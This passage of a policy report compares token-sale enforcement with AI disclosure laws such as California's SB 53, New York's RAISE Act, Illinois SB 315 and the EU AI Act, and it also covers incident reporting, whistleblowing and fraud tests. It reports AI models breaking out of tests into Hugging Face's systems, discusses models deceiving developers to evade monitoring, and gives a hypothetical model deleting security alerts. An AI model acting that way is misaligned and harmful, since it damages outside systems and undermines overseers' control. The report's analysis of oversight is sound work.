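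Investigators could disprove each of Centra's main claims by asking Visa, Mastercard or Harvard, without working out whether the team could have built the card in time. The SEC's case against REcoin in September 2017 was similar. REcoin's founder, Maksim Zaslavskiy, had told buyers that real estate backed the token, but the company owned none.

PlexCoin is a partial exception. In December 2017 the SEC sued its promoters, who had promised a profit of 1,354% in less than a month. This forecast was so absurd that it was hard to see how anyone could have believed it. The SEC also accused the promoters of lying about existing facts, including who worked on the project and how they were using the money. A more ordinary forecast, such as a promise to launch a network within 18 months, would have been much harder to challenge as fraud, because courts ask whether the speaker believed it and had a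 reasonable basis for it.

### Private suits and the states

Buyers of Tezos tokens brought their own combined lawsuit, alleging that the project's founders and its Swiss foundation had sold unregistered securities. The project had raised $232 million in July 2017 for a new blockchain, and a public quarrel between the founders and the foundation's head then delayed the launch. In 2020 a court approved a $25 million settlement, about 11% of the amount raised, before lawyers' fees.

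The SEC never brought a case against Tezos, so without the private suit those buyers would have got nothing back. The network had launched in 2018, after a delay, and by the time of the settlement a token was worth several times its price in the sale, so anyone who had kept their tokens was well ahead. The lawsuit succeeded even though the project had done well, because the claim was about registration.

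State regulators moved faster than the federal courts. In May 2018 an association of US state and Canadian provincial regulators announced Operation Cryptosweep. In a few weeks, more than 40 authorities had opened nearly 70 inquiries and brought or completed 35 enforcement actions. Many state authorities can issue an emergency order before going to court. Texas issued one in January 2018 against BitConnect, which was promising very high returns and preparing another token sale. BitConnect closed its lending scheme less than two weeks later. It gave the regulators' orders as one of its reasons.

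The order probably kept some people from investing, but it came too late for most of BitConnect's victims. US prosecutors later put the fraud at $2.4 billion worldwide. In 2023 a court ordered $17 million in restitution for about 800 victims, less than 1% of the $2.4 billion.

### Bans in China and South Korea

On 4 September 2017 China's central bank and six other agencies banned ICOs and told those who had completed one to return the money. An official study had counted 65 offerings that had raised about 2.6 billion yuan (roughly $390 million) from some 105,000 people. In July 2018 the central bank said 85 platforms for token sales and 88 cryptocurrency exchanges had closed. The government had enough control over China's banks and internet companies to end the domestic market quickly, but some sellers moved abroad.

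South Korea announced its own ban on 29 September 2017, without passing a specific law to support it. In January 2019 its financial regulator published a survey of 22 Korean companies that had held ICOs since then, mostly through shell companies in places such as Singapore. They had raised about 566 billion won, or roughly $500 million, much of it from Koreans. The regulator kept the ban, although Korean companies had continued to sell tokens to Korean buyers. The ban had mainly moved the contracts abroad, where those buyers would find it harder to sue.

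### What the cases had to prove

The table compares the main US cases. The amounts for Munchee, Airfox and Paragon are small, but the SEC used these early cases to try to set a pattern for the rest.

| Case | Main legal claim | Raised | Penalty | Returned to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munchee | Unregistered sale | $60,000 | None | All |
| Airfox | Unregistered sale | $15m | $250,000 | Refunds offered; first deadline missed |
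| Paragon | Unregistered sale | $12m | $250,000 | Refunds offered; first deadline missed |
| Telegram | Unregistered sale | $1.7bn | $18.5m | $1.2bn |
| Kik | Unregistered sale | $100m | $5m | None ordered |
| Block.one | Unregistered sale | $4.1bn | $24m | None ordered |
| Tezos (private suit) | Unregistered sale | $232m | None | $25m, before legal fees |
| Centra Tech | Fraud | More than $25m | Prison for founders | $33.4m seized, available for victims |

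Seven of the eight cases were about registration. These are famous cases, not a random sample, so the proportion does not apply to all token cases, and many less prominent ones involved plain theft. But the pattern holds for the cases involving the largest sums. Nobody had to prove that the roadmap was false in any of the registration cases.

Under the Howey test, a token is a security partly because the seller has promised to do work that should make it more valuable. The SEC could therefore use the roadmap in a white paper as evidence of such a promise, without asking whether the team would keep it. Dishonest teams that had copied their plans had the same duty to register as honest teams with good ones.

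This made the cases easier to prove, but sellers could still argue for years over whether a sale met the Howey test, which depends on the facts of each sale. In the SEC's long case against Ripple, a payments company, a judge decided in 2023 that Ripple's direct sales of its token to institutions were investment contracts but its anonymous sales on exchanges were not. Someone buying on an exchange could hardly have been expected to know whether the sale was an investment contract.

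When a regulator won such a case, buyers also did not learn whether the product would ever work. They got information, a refund or nothing, depending mostly on when the regulator acted and how much money was left. Munchee and Telegram returned most or all of the money because the SEC intervened before either had delivered any tokens. Buyers in the large sales that had already finished recovered little.

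### Rules written for tokens

The European Union has since written token rules that don't depend on a test like Howey. Its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation has applied to ordinary tokens since 30 December 2024. Anyone offering such a token to the public must publish a white paper covering set topics, including who is behind the project, how the money will be used, and past and future milestones. Some small offers are exempt, such as those that raise less than €1 million in a year. The white paper must be fair, clear and not misleading, and it cannot make claims about the token's future value. Ordinary buyers who purchase from the seller generally have 14 days to change their minds, unless the token is already trading.

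The seller must send the white paper to a national regulator before publishing it, but the regulator does not approve it. If the document is misleading or incomplete, buyers can claim their losses from the company and its managers, but they must show that the faulty information influenced their decision to buy or sell. A missed milestone alone would not be enough for a claim, since the white paper may have described the plan accurately at the time.

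In the United States, SEC commissioner Hester Peirce proposed in February 2020 to exempt token projects from the registration rules for three years while they built a working, decentralised network, meaning one that no single group controls. In return, each team would have to publish its source code, its token holdings and a development plan with a timeline. Fraud would remain illegal. In April 2021 Peirce added progress updates every six months and a final report, in which either an outside lawyer would explain why the network had reached its goal or the team would announce that it was registering its tokens. The SEC did not adopt either version.

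The SEC revived much of the idea on 18 August 2026, when it proposed Regulation Crypto Assets. The proposal would create two new exemptions from registration, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Under the first, a start-up could sell up to $5 million of tokens over four years after certifying that it intends to finish the promised work in that time. Under the second, other sellers could raise up to $20 million a year with unaudited accounts, or $75 million with audited ones, and buyers who do not meet the official wealth or income tests could spend no more than 10% of their annual income or net worth, whichever is greater.

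The average ICO of early 2018, at $26 million, would have fitted under the higher limit. Kik, Telegram and Block.one would not.

Sellers using either exemption would have to describe their promises, development plan and progress so far. They would also have to disclose the token supply, insiders' holdings, any limits on when insiders could sell, and who could change the smart contract. Researchers found gaps between white papers and code in 2017 on almost exactly these points. The disclosure would have to match what the seller said on its website, on social media and in its white paper.

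At the end, the seller would disclose in a transition report whether it had completed the promised work. This would create a public record of kept and broken promises, which none of the studies of the ICO boom had. The proposed requirements are weaker than Peirce's in two respects. Start-ups would update their disclosures once a year instead of every six months, and the seller, rather than an outside lawyer, would analyze whether it had met the conditions for leaving the system.

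A seller could also leave by abandoning its project. The proposed safe harbour would treat the investment contract as over once the seller had "completed or otherwise permanently ceased" the promised work, made no new promises and filed its report. This makes some sense, because buyers can't reasonably expect profits from work that everyone knows has stopped. But a team that gave up could reach the same legal position as a team that finished. Sullivan & Cromwell also ask the SEC to clarify that a start-up would not lose the exemption if it failed to keep its promises. That would protect start-ups that fail honestly, but buyers would have to prove that a dishonest team never meant to deliver.

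The proposal and an SEC interpretation from March 2026 also give sellers a reason to be vague. WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026) explains that a token can become subject to an investment contract when the seller promises essential work from which buyers would reasonably expect a profit. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, the interpretation adds that vague promises, such as those without milestones or funding, probably would not create that expectation.

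Suppose one team promises to open a storage network by June 2028 and publishes a budget of $10 million, while another says only that it hopes to transform storage. The first has probably sold an investment contract and needs to register or use an exemption. The second may have no such duty, though it has given its buyers less information. The SEC encourages sellers to give timelines and milestones, and a careful buyer should prefer a team that does. But a seller's lawyer might well advise against it, because specific promises can create the duty to register. The European rules avoid this problem, because the duty to publish a white paper comes from offering the token to the public, however little the seller promises.

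None of the American rules were final by early December 2026. Comments on the proposal closed on 20 October. States and watchdog groups asked the SEC to withdraw it, while the industry supported it and wanted higher limits, according to Law360's *SEC Crypto Offering Plan Draws State Outcry, Industry Ideas*. States have reason to object because the proposal would stop them from applying their own registration rules to these sales, though they could still pursue fraud. On 24 November, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Chris Van Hollen and Tina Smith also called for its withdrawal, according to Ishtiaque's *US Senators Warn SEC's Crypto Proposal Could Weaken Securities Laws and Oversight* (2026).

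Congress has been no quicker. The CLARITY Act, a much broader bill on crypto markets, needed 60 votes to advance in the Senate on 15 September and got 49 (CBS News, 2026, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*). The bill will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 (Daodu, 2026, *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?*). Two House Democrats have raised the possibility of a new version in 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Horsford, Gottheimer Point to Possible New CLARITY Act Version in 2027*). For now, American token sellers have to work with the Howey test, the March interpretation and the older exemptions.

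### Whether enforcement came late and hit the wrong people

Critics complain that the SEC acted too late to help buyers and too harshly against people who had done nothing dishonest.

The complaint that regulators acted too late is hard to rebut. In November 2018, after the boom had ended, the SEC imposed its first penalties purely for failing to register an ICO. It settled with Block.one 15 months after the company's sale ended, and won its judgment against Kik three years after the Kin sale. A seller watching in early 2018 would have seen a warning, a refund by a small restaurant app and a few prosecutions of obvious frauds.

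The other complaint also has some merit. The SEC did not charge either Kik or Telegram with fraud. In September 2019 Kik's chief executive announced that the company would close its messaging app and cut its staff from more than 100 to 19, and blamed the cost of the SEC's lawsuit. Another company bought the app and kept it running. After the Telegram settlement, Peirce publicly asked whom the SEC had protected by stopping the project. WilmerHale calls the period before the new proposal one of "enforcement-driven regulation", in which companies had to learn the rules from cases against other companies. The law firm Dechert reports the criticism that the old approach pushed some sellers abroad and left American investors with fewer protections. Both firms represent crypto companies, but South Korea's experience supports the point about sellers moving abroad.

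The SEC replied that the rules were already established and public. Howey had been the law for seventy years, the SEC had applied it to tokens in the DAO report, and Airfox and Paragon had gone ahead with their sales after that report. Jay Clayton, then the SEC's chairman, told the Senate in February 2018 that every ICO he had seen was a security. On this view, even honest sellers had no right to skip registration, because buyers cannot tell who is honest without the information it provides.

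That is a good answer for sales like Munchee's, where the company openly told buyers to expect a profit. It works less well for projects that really wanted to build a network for people to use. Registration rules written for company shares fitted those projects badly, and the SEC took until 2026 to propose rules that might fit better. The SEC could have offered a workable way to comply much earlier while still stopping the obvious cases.

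Phua and colleagues found that contradictory listings dropped after regulatory news, which is some evidence that enforcement also changed how other sellers behaved. But nobody has separated enforcement's effect on the size of the market from that of the crash, which would have ended most of the sales anyway.

### What carries over to AI

The registration cases suggest that a regulator should tie an AI developer's duties to something the developer does, such as training a model above a certain size or releasing it. The regulator could then check whether and when the developer filed a report. If the law only forbade false promises, the regulator would have to judge a forecast about safeguards for a model that did not yet exist, and would probably have to wait until the forecast failed.

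The trigger has to be clear enough that developers can't argue about it for years, as coin sellers did over the Howey test. The amount of computing used in training is a fairly clear trigger, but the condition for Anthropic's 14-day wait, that a model "advances the frontier of capabilities", is not.

A developer's duty also shouldn't grow as its promises become more precise. A law that only makes developers follow the frameworks they publish gives them a reason to write vague ones, just as the SEC's current reading of Howey rewards sellers who promise nothing definite. AI transparency laws can reduce this problem by specifying what a framework must contain.

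Penalties need to be large compared with what the developer gains by ignoring the rule, which for a leading AI company could be billions of dollars. A fine on the scale of Block.one's would be a minor business expense. A filed report may still be wrong, so someone has to read it and be able to test its claims.

The timing of regulation matters most. Regulators acted early enough to protect buyers at Munchee and Telegram by stepping in before launch, but with AI, waiting until launch may be too late. OpenAI had not yet released one of the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, so a duty that began at release would not have applied to it. For harms of that kind, the duty has to begin during training or testing, when only the developer knows what the model can do.

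## Using disclosure laws to get evidence from AI developers

Before August 2025, outsiders knew little about the dangers of AI models beyond what developers chose to publish. The European Union and California have since required the largest developers to document how they manage those dangers, and similar laws in New York and Illinois start in 2027. Most of these duties apply when a developer trains or releases a large model, whether or not it has made any voluntary safety promises.

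### What the public can read and what only governments receive

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

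A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including the developer's danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks from models it uses internally. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it.

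The developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. A system card can serve as the report if it contains all of this. A frontier developer below the revenue limit only has to give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and a way for people to contact the company.

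State officials receive some evidence that the public does not. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company. Developers report serious incidents to the same office. California's public records law exempts both kinds of document, so a journalist can't get them with a records request. Starting in January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report on incidents that combines the details and leaves out the companies' names.

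New York's RAISE Act is now very similar to California's law. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaced an earlier version of the act with one that uses California's definitions and most of its duties. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles the same ten topics, and must report on internal risks at least every three months unless the state agrees to a longer interval. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement that names its contacts and main owners. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, adds that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can make further rules.

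Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models. Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, a version of the bill from before its final passage, repeats California's list of required framework topics almost word for word. The duties to file a disclosure statement and protect whistleblowers begin on 1 January 2027, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the framework and audit duties start a year later.

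The EU's AI Act has no revenue test. It presumes a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. It must then assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

The details are in a code of practice from July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the law. Signatories send their full framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. They publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks. A European regulator therefore sees much more than a Californian one, but the European public may see less than Californians do. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it has to show in some other way that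 it complies with the same law.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500m | As California | Developers of the most advanced models; main duties on large ones | Models above 10²⁵ operations |
| For the public | Framework; report with each release | As California | Framework | Summary of training data; other summaries where needed |
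| For government only | Incident reports; summaries of internal risk | As California | As California | Full framework, model reports, incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | As New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |

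The Illinois penalties and deadline come from a summary by Carahsoft, a technology distributor. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Under the EU code, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

California and New York let developers redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A reader can therefore list the redactions and ask about any that lack a reason, and the original should still exist if a state attorney general later sues. Signatories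 of the EU code can omit anything from their public summaries that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information.

The American penalties are small. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and a far smaller share of OpenAI's. Even Block.one's penalty was 0.6% of what the company raised. The EU's maximum fine for an AI developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. In all three states only the attorney general can seek these fines. California's apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that never published a transparency report would face no fine under SB 53.

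### The documents that should exist for OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI suspected from 6 August 2026 that its Astra model was Critical, and released it broadly on 3 September. The table lists the main documents that should exist because of these events and OpenAI's status as a large developer. The European entries assume that OpenAI also released Astra in the EU on 3 September.

| Document | Due | Where to look | What its absence would show |
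|---|---|---|---|
| Framework under SB 53 | Since January 2026 | OpenAI's website | A breach |
| Transparency report | 3 September | OpenAI's website, in or near the system card | A breach, however safe the model |
| Changed framework, with reasons | 30 days after a material change | OpenAI's website; outside archives | A breach, if OpenAI made such a change |
| Summary of internal risk | Every three months, or on OpenAI's schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing, since outsiders can't see it |
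| Incident report | 15 days after discovery | The same office | Nothing, for the same reason |
| EU summary of training data | 3 September | OpenAI's website | A breach |
| EU model report | 3 September | The Commission's AI Office; perhaps a public summary | Little, since a public summary is not always necessary |

The checker should first find out which framework has legal force. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian and European rules, but its promise to halt development of a Critical model comes from the Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary. If the Frontier Governance Framework does not repeat or incorporate that promise, OpenAI could probably break it without breaching SB 53. Comparing the two frameworks would show which promises appear only in the voluntary one, and OpenAI could then explain why it left them out of the other.

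The transparency report's contents matter more than its title. For example, a long account of hacking tests would not make up for failing to say how far outside evaluators took part. If OpenAI published the information on 10 September, a week after the release, it would have missed the deadline even if the information was all accurate. An outsider can show this with a dated copy of the page, without making any judgement about cybersecurity.

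OpenAI already suspected in August that Astra was Critical, but no transparency report was due because it hadn't yet deployed the model. Under SB 53, making a model available to others counts as deployment unless the purpose is mainly development or evaluation. In the four weeks before the release, the summary of internal risk was the only routine report from which the state would have learned about Astra. If OpenAI sends its summaries at the end of each calendar quarter, the one covering August would have arrived on 30 September, almost four weeks after the public began using the model. The state could have read about Astra on 7 August, but only because OpenAI chose to announce its suspicion.

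Outsiders can still ask about the confidential documents. OpenAI could say which reporting schedule it gave the state, and whether the summary covering August included Astra, without revealing anything useful to an attacker. Outsiders can send these questions through the contact method that each transparency report must include. A refusal to answer would not show that OpenAI had missed a filing, but a buyer or investor with some bargaining power could make an answer a condition of the deal.

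It can be harder to tell whether a law covers a model from a less prominent company. SB 53 does not require developers to publish how much computing power they used, so an outsider who finds no report may be unable to tell whether the developer broke the law or the model fell below the computing threshold. By January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, taking into account whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

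### How a developer can comply with a weak framework

The American laws mostly require a developer to write a framework and follow it, but let the developer decide how strict it should be. When SB 53 was still a bill, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for companies' plans.

Suppose developer A promises to hold back any model that gives a novice real help with a known biological weapon until outsiders have spent 200 hours attacking its safeguards. Developer B sets its threshold at a model that can design a new pathogen unaided, and promises whatever outside testing it considers appropriate. Both have described their thresholds and their use of outside assessors, as SB 53 requires. If A releases such a model after only 150 hours of attacks, it has broken the law, even though B could legally release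 the same model with no outside testing.

A buyer who hears that a model complies with SB 53 should therefore ask to see the framework. The buyer can interpret compliance only by knowing which duties the developer set itself, and the eight fields can help identify them. Illinois's audits will not change this. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that auditors will check companies against the companies' own standards.

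These laws can still make a voluntary promise legally binding. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex would once have affected only OpenAI's reputation, but SB 53 made it an allegation of unlawful conduct. The law can also hold a company to promises stricter than the legal minimum. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, so the company could weaken the framework weeks before the public found out. If Anthropic included its promise of same-day publication in its SB 53 framework, it would be legally required to publish changes that quickly. However, this also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep stricter promises out of the framework.

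Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They describe an evidence dilemma, in which a government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules in the meantime. Developers have much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices and gives public bodies a role in verifying what they report.

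*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, compares the three state laws and finds that all are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Anthropic's decision to abandon its sixfold testing margin supports this, since a legislature would have taken much longer to correct such a rule.

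There is also a political argument for disclosure laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of bills up to June 2026, finds that the strictest state proposals failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. In New York, the RAISE Act originally required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). Those provisions would have given courts a standard for judging a company's framework. The March 2026 amendment replaced the original text, and the new text does not include the ban on releasing such models.

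The argument for trust is strong where nobody yet knows the right test or threshold, but weaker for basic precautions that a regulator could already specify, such as keeping logs of what a model does during dangerous tests. SB 53 also provides little verification. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' incident reports, but does not give it power to test a model or demand the full assessment behind a summary. The European Commission has been able to do both under the AI Act since August 2026.

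Singer and colleagues accept that California will have to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure the government hears about serious incidents. Their report discloses that one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, and that Dean Ball, who advised on it, has since joined OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, now works for the California office that receives the reports. Readers should know about these jobs when judging the report's case for trusting developers, though they don't make its argument wrong.

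Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants federal agencies to be able to turn industry's best practices into minimum standards. California's government moved in the same direction before SB 53 had been in force for a year. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 18 November 2026) recommended that the state, not the companies, set the baseline, with independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use.

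### Incidents that developers did not have to report

The reporting rule in California's SB 53 failed an early and important test. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the state said the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting.

The reason is SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law reserves that term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A break-in that hurt nobody and caused less damage than that can qualify only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that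 showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Such deception doesn't count if it happened in a test designed to bring it out.

The state's reading is at least reasonable, because a model can escape from a test environment without deceiving anyone. One could still argue that the July break-in met the last of these conditions, since OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, not their willingness to deceive OpenAI. The problem is with the definition, because a lawmaker who wanted early warning of catastrophes would want to hear about escapes that did little damage, since they come before more damaging ones.

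New York's shorter deadline would have made no difference, because the New York State Senate adopted the same definition and the 72 hours would never have started. The EU code, by contrast, lists serious cybersecurity breaches as a separate type of incident and doesn't require a death or a billion-dollar loss.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the omission a mistake and told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it. The governor's November recommendations include wider incident reporting. A simple version would require a developer to report within three days whenever its model gains access to an outside system without permission, regardless of the damage. State staff would have to sort through more reports of minor events, but officials would not depend on the developer's judgement of how close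 it had come to a catastrophe.

In the meantime, victims can report incidents themselves. California lets the public use the same reporting system as developers, and New York will too. But officials can choose whether to review reports from the public, whereas they must review those from developers. A victim also usually knows far less than the developer about what the model was doing and why.

Even the reports that developers file may stay with a single state. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share them securely through a platform that financial regulators already run. New York's law lets its new office share reports with other government bodies, so other states might learn of a danger without passing a disclosure law, though the public still wouldn't see the reports.

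### Which employees can report safely

If a developer leaves a danger out of its summaries, its employees are the most likely to know. SB 53 forbids developers to silence or punish a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened other safeguards that critics had wanted.

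Suppose three people working at a developer see in a log that a model has been deleting security alerts. SB 53 clearly protects the first, whose job is to assess the model's dangers. The second, an engineer who maintains the company's servers, may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected violations of law but not those who report something dangerous but legal. The third works for an outside contractor and is unlikely to count as the developer's employee.

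SB 53 protects covered employees who report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or people in the company with authority over the employee or the problem. Journalists whom these employees contact should know that the law does not protect leaks to newspapers.

Within those limits, the protection is fairly strong. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their being fired, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to each person who reports through it, and share the reports with their directors every quarter. From January 2027, the attorney general must produce an annual summary of employees' reports with the names removed.

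New York's act contains no whistleblower protection, but Illinois's does, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes its internal reporting rules as stronger than those of the other states. The EU protects more people than California does. Its whistleblower directive, which has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026, extends to contractors and to people who go public after the authorities have failed to act.

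### The European Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

European officials did not need an incident report to start asking questions. After the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the Commission had by mid-October 2026 asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, which relied on Euronews. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month, and Reuters carried the report.

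The Commission may lack the power to act on these incidents. Some lawyers argue that the incidents fall under the AI Act's exemption for research, which covers testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption would matter most for the model that OpenAI had not yet released. However, the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run and apply the duties on systemic risk throughout it. The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, though it is far from clear that a closed test becomes a real-world one when the model escapes. Europe has stricter incident rules than California, but if the lawyers are right, it would have much the same gap.

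A formal investigation could still produce much better evidence than a company's website. The Commission can demand documents, including the logs and test plans that would show what OpenAI knew and when, and it can fine a company that withholds them or supplies false ones. But officials have to protect trade secrets, so the public may get only a decision and a summary of the reasons.

### What the pending bills would add

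California may soon require more evidence about AI that helps build better AI. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker have introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. It would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving developers can devote to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. The Office of Emergency Services would adjust the limits every quarter. The developers would also have to produce monthly safety reports and have them independently verified, whereas the state now gets an unverified summary about four times a year.

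On 7 December lawmakers also presented a package of bills that would temporarily halt work on self-improving AI, create safety standards and require emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Safety standards would address the main weakness of SB 53, since a developer could no longer comply just by following its own weak framework. A cap on computing power would also need verification, because developers would have an incentive to classify work on self-improvement as something else.

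Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major federal proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see the evidence that developers now only summarise. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

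Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that a draft bill two House members released in June would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. But it would also stop states, for three years, from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. The effect on outsiders would depend on whether the federal disclosures were at least as detailed as California's.

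The states have prepared for some federal rules. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three state laws let a developer meet certain state duties by following an equivalent federal standard. In California and New York, this applies to incident reporting. California would let a developer report only to the federal government, while New York would still require a copy of each report at the same time.

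## Deciding whether a safety statement was legally false

A developer can publish every report the disclosure laws require and still mislead its readers. Courts have long experience deciding when a company's statement was false, but they don't treat every broken promise as a lie. If a company promises in March to hire outside testers and has hired none by December, it has broken its promise, but its March statement was false only if it never meant to hire them or already knew it couldn't.

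The US Supreme Court applied this reasoning in 2001 to Wharf, a Hong Kong company that had sold an American firm an option to buy 10% of a cable television business. Wharf secretly intended never to honour the option. The Court held that this was securities fraud because Wharf was lying when it made the promise.

Someone who suspects that a safety promise was a lie needs evidence from the time of the promise. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge in 2026, for example, doesn't show that it made the pledge in 2023 without intending to keep it. A 2023 email in which executives agreed never to pause would show that, but outsiders seldom see such emails before a lawsuit.

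### The tests for securities fraud

The most demanding tests come from private lawsuits under Rule 10b-5, an SEC rule against deceiving people who buy or sell investments. The rule can cover any public statement that investors might reasonably rely on, including a safety framework or a system card.

A court first separates facts from forecasts and opinions. "Our filter blocked 97% of attacks in March" is either true or false. Opinions are harder to judge, and the Supreme Court explained how to treat them in a 2015 case about Omnicare, a company that supplied drugs to nursing homes. Omnicare had told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful, and the government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion is false if the speaker doesn't hold it, or if it contains a false statement of fact.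 It can also mislead by leaving out how the speaker arrived at it. For example, a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful implies that it has made a serious effort to find out whether it is.

A developer that says it believes a model's remaining risk is low similarly implies that someone has tested the model. If most of its own testers had warned of a high risk, the statement could mislead investors even if the chief executive believed it. One dissenting tester would probably not make the statement misleading, because the Court accepted that companies form opinions by weighing conflicting views.

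The false statement must also be material. Under the Supreme Court's test, it is material if a reasonable investor would probably have thought that the truth significantly changed the overall picture. For an event that may never happen, judges consider both its probability and its size. A 1% chance of an accident costing $50 billion could matter about as much as a certain loss of $500 million, though judges don't literally multiply the two. Because the test concerns investors, a lapse that endangered a town without threatening the company's value might not be material under securities law.

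Vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, fails the legal test because no reasonable investor would act on it. Anthropic's talk of the "strongest safeguards", reported in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, would probably count as puffery unless the company had tied it to a particular test. General statements about compliance can fail for the same reason. The insurer Cigna told investors that it had policies and procedures for complying with the law, and regulators later stopped it from signing up new Medicare customers because of serious failings. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected the investors' suit because the statements were too generic to rely on. Many sentences in safety frameworks are no more specific than Cigna's statements.

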